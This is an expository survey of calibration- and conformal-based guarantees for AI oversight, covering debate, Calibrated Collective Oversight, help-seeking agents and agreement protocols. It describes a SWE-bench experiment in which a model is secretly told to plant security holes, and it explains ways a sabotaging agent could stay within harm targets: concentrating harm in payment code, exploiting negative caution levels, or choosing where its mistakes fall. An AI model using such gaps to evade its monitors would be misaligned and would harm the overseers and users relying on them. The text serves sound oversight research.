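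A prover with a wrong answer loses a debate of $d$ rounds with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, whatever its strategy. For $\rho=4$ and three rounds, this bound is 1 in 64, so the prover loses at least one of 191 debates with 95 percent probability. An honest prover that can find arguments within the limit never loses. The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions.

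The second debater's odds depend only on the structure of the argument and the answers the prover has committed to. The prover gains nothing from studying earlier debates, as long as it can't predict the next random pick. Li and colleagues also expect this kind of equilibrium to be easier to reach in training, though they report no experiment. The drawback is the number of debates required. They prove that any checker that can only ask for human verdicts on individual claims needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates, so the number can't be reduced by more than a constant factor.

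## Do papers on AI oversight confuse adaptive outcomes with adaptive tests?

Six texts on AI oversight from 2024 or later contain no conclusion that depends on confusing adaptive outcomes with adaptive tests. All six use calibration, multicalibration, outcome indistinguishability or an online conformal guarantee to support the oversight of AI systems. There is no well-known systematic count of how often such texts make this mistake, and six texts picked for their topic are weak evidence of the rate. Even in a random sample of six, finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of almost 40 percent.

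A conformal guarantee limits how often something goes wrong, such as how often a list of possible diagnoses leaves out the right one. In the online version, a procedure adjusts a threshold after every round and requires no assumptions about where the outcomes come from, so an adversary may choose them. As *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains, the guarantee then holds on average over all rounds, not for each round.

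Three of the texts concern systems that act or forecast round by round. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) gives a way to limit how often an AI agent takes harmful actions. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to limit how often an agent works alone when help would have improved its answer. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a model and a human, such as a doctor, exchange forecasts until they agree. Of the other three texts, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) contains the revised proofs for prover-estimator debate, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies mathematical estimates, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*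 lists open problems.

Writers could make three mistakes. They could call a guarantee "adversarial" without saying what the adversary controls, or extend a guarantee to tests outside its class. They could also be too cautious and deny that a guarantee covers a test in its class just because someone picked the test late.

| Text | What may adapt | What stays fixed | What it concludes about other tests |
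|---|---|---|---|
| Overman and Bayati | the situations the agent faces | the overseers' scoring rules, the definition of harm, the fallback action | nothing |
| Kiyani and colleagues | the tasks, and the score that decides when to ask for help | the definition of useful help | nothing |
| Collina and colleagues (introduction) | the outcomes and the human's messages | the rule that groups days by the two latest forecasts | the guarantee does not cover the whole conversation |
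| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | the estimator | the prover to which the estimator responds | the construction works only for a prover fixed beforehand |
| Christiano and colleagues | the arguments the estimator receives | in the calibration version, a set of predictors and a distribution | a fixed class of observers is a different problem |
| UK AISI | not specified | not specified | nothing, since it poses an open problem |

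None of the six papers extends a guarantee to new tests, and none denies that a guarantee covers tests chosen late from within the class. On a strict reading, one sentence in Collina and colleagues uses "adversarial" too loosely, because it places calibration in a "sequential adversarial setting" without identifying an adversary. The theorem that follows is clearer, since it holds against any agent the model converses with. So none of the six papers confuses adaptive outcomes with adaptive tests, or one does if the reader objects to that sentence.

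### An agent with an adjustable level of caution

Overman and Bayati call their method Calibrated Collective Oversight. At each step an agent proposes several actions and gives each one a utility $U(a)$. One of the actions is a fallback $a_0$, such as doing nothing or deferring to a human. A panel of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, then scores every action. The penalty for an action adds up how far each overseer's score is from the same overseer's score for the fallback:

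$$\Delta(a)=\sum_i |q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)| .$$

The agent takes the action with the highest value of $U(a)-\lambda\,\Delta(a)$, where $\lambda$ is the level of caution. Suppose a thorough software patch has utility 1, the fallback is a minimal patch with utility 0.3, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 2 in total. If $\lambda=0.2$, the thorough patch has a value of $1-0.4=0.6$ and the agent chooses it, but if $\lambda=0.4$, its value drops to 0.2 and the agent chooses the fallback. The overseers don't need to agree on what is good. Because $\Delta$ uses absolute values, a patch they all score above the fallback gets the same penalty as one they all score below it by the same amount.

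After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the patch contained a security hole. The caution level then changes according to

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate of harm and $\eta$ is a step size. With a target of 5 percent and $\eta=0.3$, a harmful patch raises the caution level by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes nineteen harmless patches to undo the effect of one harmful patch. This rule comes from conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024 to carry conformal methods over from predictions to actions.

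The guarantee depends on the agent being "eventually safe", meaning that harm stops once the caution level is high enough. Overman and Bayati derive this from two assumptions: the fallback never causes a loss, and every other action has a positive penalty. With finitely many situations and actions, the penalty outweighs every advantage in utility at some level $\bar\lambda$, and the agent always takes the fallback. But if every overseer gives a harmful patch the same score as the fallback, the patch's penalty is zero, and no level of caution will stop the agent from choosing it.

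### Why the average loss approaches the target

The proof adds up the updates. Over $T$ rounds, every caution level except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

$$\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1=\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta T}.$$

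The average loss can therefore be far above the target only if the caution level has risen a lot. It can't rise far, though. At $\bar\lambda$ or above, the agent takes the fallback, the loss is zero, and the caution level does not go up. From below $\bar\lambda$, one update adds at most $\eta$. If the caution level starts no higher than $\bar\lambda+\eta$, it stays there or below, and

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\le\alpha+\frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_1+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

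The proof never uses probabilities, so it works for any sequence of situations, including one that an opponent chooses to cause trouble.

The bound is tighter when the overseers' scores separate the alternatives more clearly from the fallback. Suppose utilities differ by at most 1 and the overseers' scores for every alternative differ from those for the fallback by at least 0.5 in total. Then $\bar\lambda$ is at most 2. With $\eta=0.3$, a starting level of zero and 300 rounds, a target of 5 percent guarantees an average loss of at most 7.6 percent. If the scores differ by only 0.1 in total, $\bar\lambda$ can be as high as 10, and the guarantee weakens to 16.4 percent.

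The same equation shows that an overseer who sets a target of 5 percent should expect a harm rate of about 5 percent, not just at most 5 percent, from an agent that would do more harm if left alone. The caution level keeps falling as long as nothing goes wrong, which gives the agent more and more freedom until it does some harm.

In the version of the rule that the theorem covers, the caution level can become negative. After 10,000 harmless rounds it would fall from 0 to $-150$, and the agent would then get a bonus for actions that the overseers flag. The agent could cause harm in more than 500 rounds in a row before the level returned to zero, and the average over the whole record would still meet the bound. Overman and Bayati avoid this in one of their experiments by never letting the level drop below zero. The upper bound still holds, because this floor can only make the agent more cautious.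 The floor also makes the bound apply to every run of consecutive rounds, since no run can then start with a negative level. If $\bar\lambda=2$, any 100 consecutive rounds contain at most 12 harmful patches, even if an auditor picks the worst such run afterwards.

An auditor who picks rounds in other ways has no such protection. If 5 percent of all changes are to payment code, the agent could put a security hole in every payment-code change and still meet a 5 percent target.

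### Can the overseer change the definition of harm?

The definition of harm can change every round. Overman and Bayati fix a single loss function, but their proof uses only the facts that each loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the loss is zero when the agent takes the fallback. The level $\bar\lambda$ depends on the utilities and the overseers' scores, not on what counts as harm. An overseer could therefore look for security holes in one round and leaks of personal data in the next without changing the bound on the average loss.

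The overseer does not even have to announce Tuesday's definition before the agent acts, because the agent has an action that is safe under every definition the overseer may use. In the sealed-envelope example, hiding the test made a large bias unavoidable because every forecast is wrong on at least one of the two tests. Prediction sets also have a safe option. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), a user writes a rule for which errors count, and the rule may depend on the true answer, which the AI doesn't know when it makes its prediction. If the AI has made too many errors, it can always list every possible answer, which guarantees that the right one is included.

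Requiring a safe fallback does limit the overseer. If "failing to fix an urgent bug" counts as harm, doing nothing is no longer safe, and the caution level may rise forever without reducing the losses. (The underlying lemma allows the fallback a small loss, as long as it never exceeds the target.) One solution is to count only harm beyond what the fallback would have caused. The fallback then has zero loss under any definition of harm, but the guarantee no longer limits the harm the fallback itself causes.

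The theorem doesn't limit the rate of harm, however, when the overseer applies a new definition of harm to past rounds, because the caution level never responded to the new kind of harm. Suppose the agent writes thorough patches for a year, none of them has a security hole, and the caution level stays at zero. In December the overseer decides that patches should not have added new outside software, but every thorough patch did. The rate of harm under the new definition is 100 percent, although the fallback would have avoided all of it.

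A result on delayed feedback shows that if the agent learns each loss at most $D$ rounds late, the bound grows by $D/T$. With 300 rounds and a delay of ten, this adds 3.3 percentage points. The argument holds no matter when the overseer settles on a definition, provided that each round's loss reaches the agent in time. If the overseer judges every round only at the end, the delay is about as long as the whole run, so the extra term is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

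The losses also have to be correct. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the feedback average out but systematic ones do not. If whoever checks the patches misses harm in 3 percent of all rounds, the agent still keeps detected harm near 5 percent, but the true rate can be 8 percent.

### Results on software patches and text games

Overman and Bayati first tested the method on 300 real programming problems from the benchmark SWE-bench. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. They tossed a coin to decide whether to secretly instruct the model to insert a security hole, designed for that problem, into the most thorough patch. They never gave this instruction for the quickest patch, which served as the fallback. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project, without knowing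 what to look for.

| Setting | Patches with a security hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm stayed close to the target, as the theorem predicts. It also did so in further runs with a single overseer and with four different fallbacks. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20 to 80 percent halfway through, the rate stayed within about two points of the target.

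The overseers contributed little. With a target of 5 percent, the method let through 15 patches with a security hole and solved 7 more problems than the fallback alone. Ignoring the overseers and choosing the thorough patch at random 9 percent of the time would also have let through about 15 and solved 13.5 percent of the problems, compared with the method's 14.3 percent, a difference of two or three problems. The rate stays on target mainly because the method receives feedback after every patch on whether it contained a hole, which a real overseer often would not find out.

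The agent in this experiment was hostile but did not adapt. A coin flip determined when it cheated, and the researchers used the same saved patches and scores to simulate every target. The theorem would also cover an agent that studies its overseers and changes its behaviour, but only if the overseers' scores still separate its harmful actions from the fallback. The experiment does not show whether the scores would still do this with such an agent.

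The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games in which players often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose among about five actions at each step, and five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for different kinds of wrongdoing. The loss was the number of ethical violations beyond those of the least harmful action available, so the fallback had zero loss by construction. This number can exceed 1, the maximum the theorem allows, but dividing by the largest possible count would fix this. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, over ten runs of 100 steps, targets of 5, 10 and 15 percent led to violation rates of 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for the unrestrained agent. The average reward was 55.5 with the 15 percent target and 54.0 without restraint, so the restraint didn't reduce the average reward in this game.

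Overman and Bayati point out that limiting the long-run rate of losses protects poorly against rare catastrophes. With a target rate of one in a thousand, an agent that takes a million actions can still cause about a thousand losses, and even one might be unacceptable.

### Asking for help and reaching agreement

Kiyani and colleagues use a similar threshold to decide when an agent should ask a human or a tool for help. The agent first produces its own answer, and a score estimates whether help would improve it. If the score is above the threshold, the agent always asks. Otherwise it asks with a small probability, because asking is the only way to find out whether help would have been useful. The guarantee covers the cases where help would have improved the answer, and limits the share of them in which the agent worked alone. The score may change from round to round. It may also be very inaccurate,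 which leads to more requests for help but not to more missed cases.

If a critic could define useful help after seeing whether the agent asked for it, the critic could call help useful only when the agent had not asked. The agent would then miss every useful case and never receive feedback about a miss. To prevent this, the critic has to settle the definition before the agent's random draw, just as the adversary in the calibration theorems has to choose the outcome before the forecaster draws its forecast.

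The bound also needs a lot of data to be tight. With a 10 percent chance of asking below the threshold, a step size of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the bound allows the rate to exceed its target by up to 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help would be useful, and by up to 6 points after 100,000. In experiments on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics problems, the actual rates were much closer to their targets than the bound requires.

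Collina and colleagues' guarantee concerns forecasts made in a daily conversation. A model forecasts an outcome, a human replies with another forecast, and they continue until they nearly agree. The tests group the days by the model's current forecast and the human's latest one. If the model and the human each use 20 possible forecasts, there are 400 groups at each stage of the conversation. The human can give any reply and react to everything so far, but the model receives the reply before it forecasts again. The reply is therefore part of the context, and the tests are announced tests.

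If both sides are calibrated in this sense, they agree to within 0.1 on 90 percent of days after at most 1,000 messages. If they exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, 100 messages are enough. According to the introduction, the forecasts need not be unbiased given the whole conversation. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts that never come up in the conversation. For example, if a doctor never let patients' reactions to touch affect a reply but later sorts the record by those reactions, the doctor is applying a test that the model could not have adjusted its forecasts for.

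Other recent papers on monitoring and assisting decisions keep their tests fixed where they set out their guarantees or methods. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes a monitor that sorts users' requests to a language model into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. In that paper, "adversarial" describes requests that someone has reworded to get past a safeguard. The underlying classifier's accuracy fell from 79 percent on ordinary requests to 59 percent on the reworded ones, but the monitor's lists of possible categories still contained the right one at least as often as the theorem guarantees. The 14 categories stay the same, so a new kind of risk would need a new analysis.

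*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) uses multicalibration to align an AI's stated confidence with people's own confidence in a guessing game, with no adversary involved. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) addresses overclaiming directly. For monitors that read a language model's internal activity, it examines which claims a calibrated alarm can support, given the information the monitor uses and the setting in which it runs.

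### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues considered a calibration condition for AI safety and then gave it up. They were looking for a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments it receives. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. Without any arguments, a sensible estimate is $20\times4.5=90$. Given a proof that the first digit is 5, the estimate should rise to 90.5, and with all twenty proofs it should equal the true sum, 78.

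Their guiding idea was that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One way to make this precise is multiaccuracy over a distribution of similar problems, with a given set of predictors in place of groups. They contrast their aim with earlier work by Boaz Barak, in which estimates should look reasonable to a large class of observers fixed in advance. Their estimator only has to satisfy the arguments it receives as input, which could allow a much wider range of arguments. This distinction is much like the one between a fixed class of tests and announced tests.

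They dropped multiaccuracy for reasons unrelated to late tests. In one simple problem, finding an exactly accurate estimate of the kind they studied is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult puzzle. In another, the natural accurate estimate was sometimes negative for a quantity that can't be negative. They also saw no good reason to prefer one distribution of problems over another.

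Christiano and colleagues left open one problem that does involve an adversary who chooses what the estimator sees. Suppose someone supplies proofs only for $\sqrt{101}$ and $\sqrt{104}$, whose digits are 5 and 9. The estimate rises to $14+18\times4.5=95$, which is further from the truth than the estimate with no proofs. Every proof is correct, but the selection is misleading. They could not say whether the estimator should detect this or whether someone else should judge the quality of the arguments.

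They hoped to use such estimators to detect when a neural network behaves well for an unusual reason, or to estimate how often it does something disastrous but too rare to show up in testing. They later turned to modelling the activity inside a network directly. UK AISI still lists heuristic arguments among its research problems. It asks for a proof of a conjecture that, roughly, striking mathematical coincidences always have an explanation a computer can check. It also asks for methods of estimating the probability of rare events without having to observe them.

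### What the UK agenda asks for

Outcome indistinguishability appears elsewhere in UK AISI's list, among the problems on debate. Some proposals for oversight rely on AI systems that reason from evidence by the rules of probability, which in general takes exponential time. The agenda suggests a weaker goal, that a system's outputs be indistinguishable from the correct probabilities given the evidence, but it doesn't specify which tests must fail to distinguish them. If every test counted, the system would have to be exactly right, which takes the computation that the weaker goal is meant to avoid.

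Researchers working on this problem therefore have to choose a class of tests. Technical papers usually make this choice explicit. For example, *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) defines the property for a "prespecified class" of tests. Researchers also have to decide whether the tests may examine the program that produces the forecasts, which an overseer may well want to do.

UK AISI's alignment team gives a related warning about guarantees from learning theory, which the tally excludes because they do not concern calibration. A guarantee that a system is right 99 percent of the time usually treats the remaining 1 percent as random. But a sufficiently capable system might be able to choose where its mistakes fall, and 100 mistakes in 10,000 answers could be disastrous if they fall on the questions that matter most, even if 100 random mistakes might be harmless. For this reason,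 UK AISI's plan for debate applies only where a few bad decisions can do little damage, and it requires training to continue while the system is in use.

### Evaluators who study the model first

Outside evaluators often decide what to test only after they have studied a model. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes an arrangement that makes this easy, in which six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Someone with this access can notice something odd and write a test for it the next day. They can then use fresh data to confirm any fault the test finds, even if no theorem covers the test.

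None of the six texts offers a guarantee that a model will pass tests of this kind, but some of the methods could use what the evaluators find. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a coding agent's patches sometimes leak personal data. The company could count leaks as harm from the next patch onwards, and Calibrated Collective Oversight would then limit them, as long as the fallback never leaks. It would still put no limit on leaks in the months of patches that the evaluator had studied.
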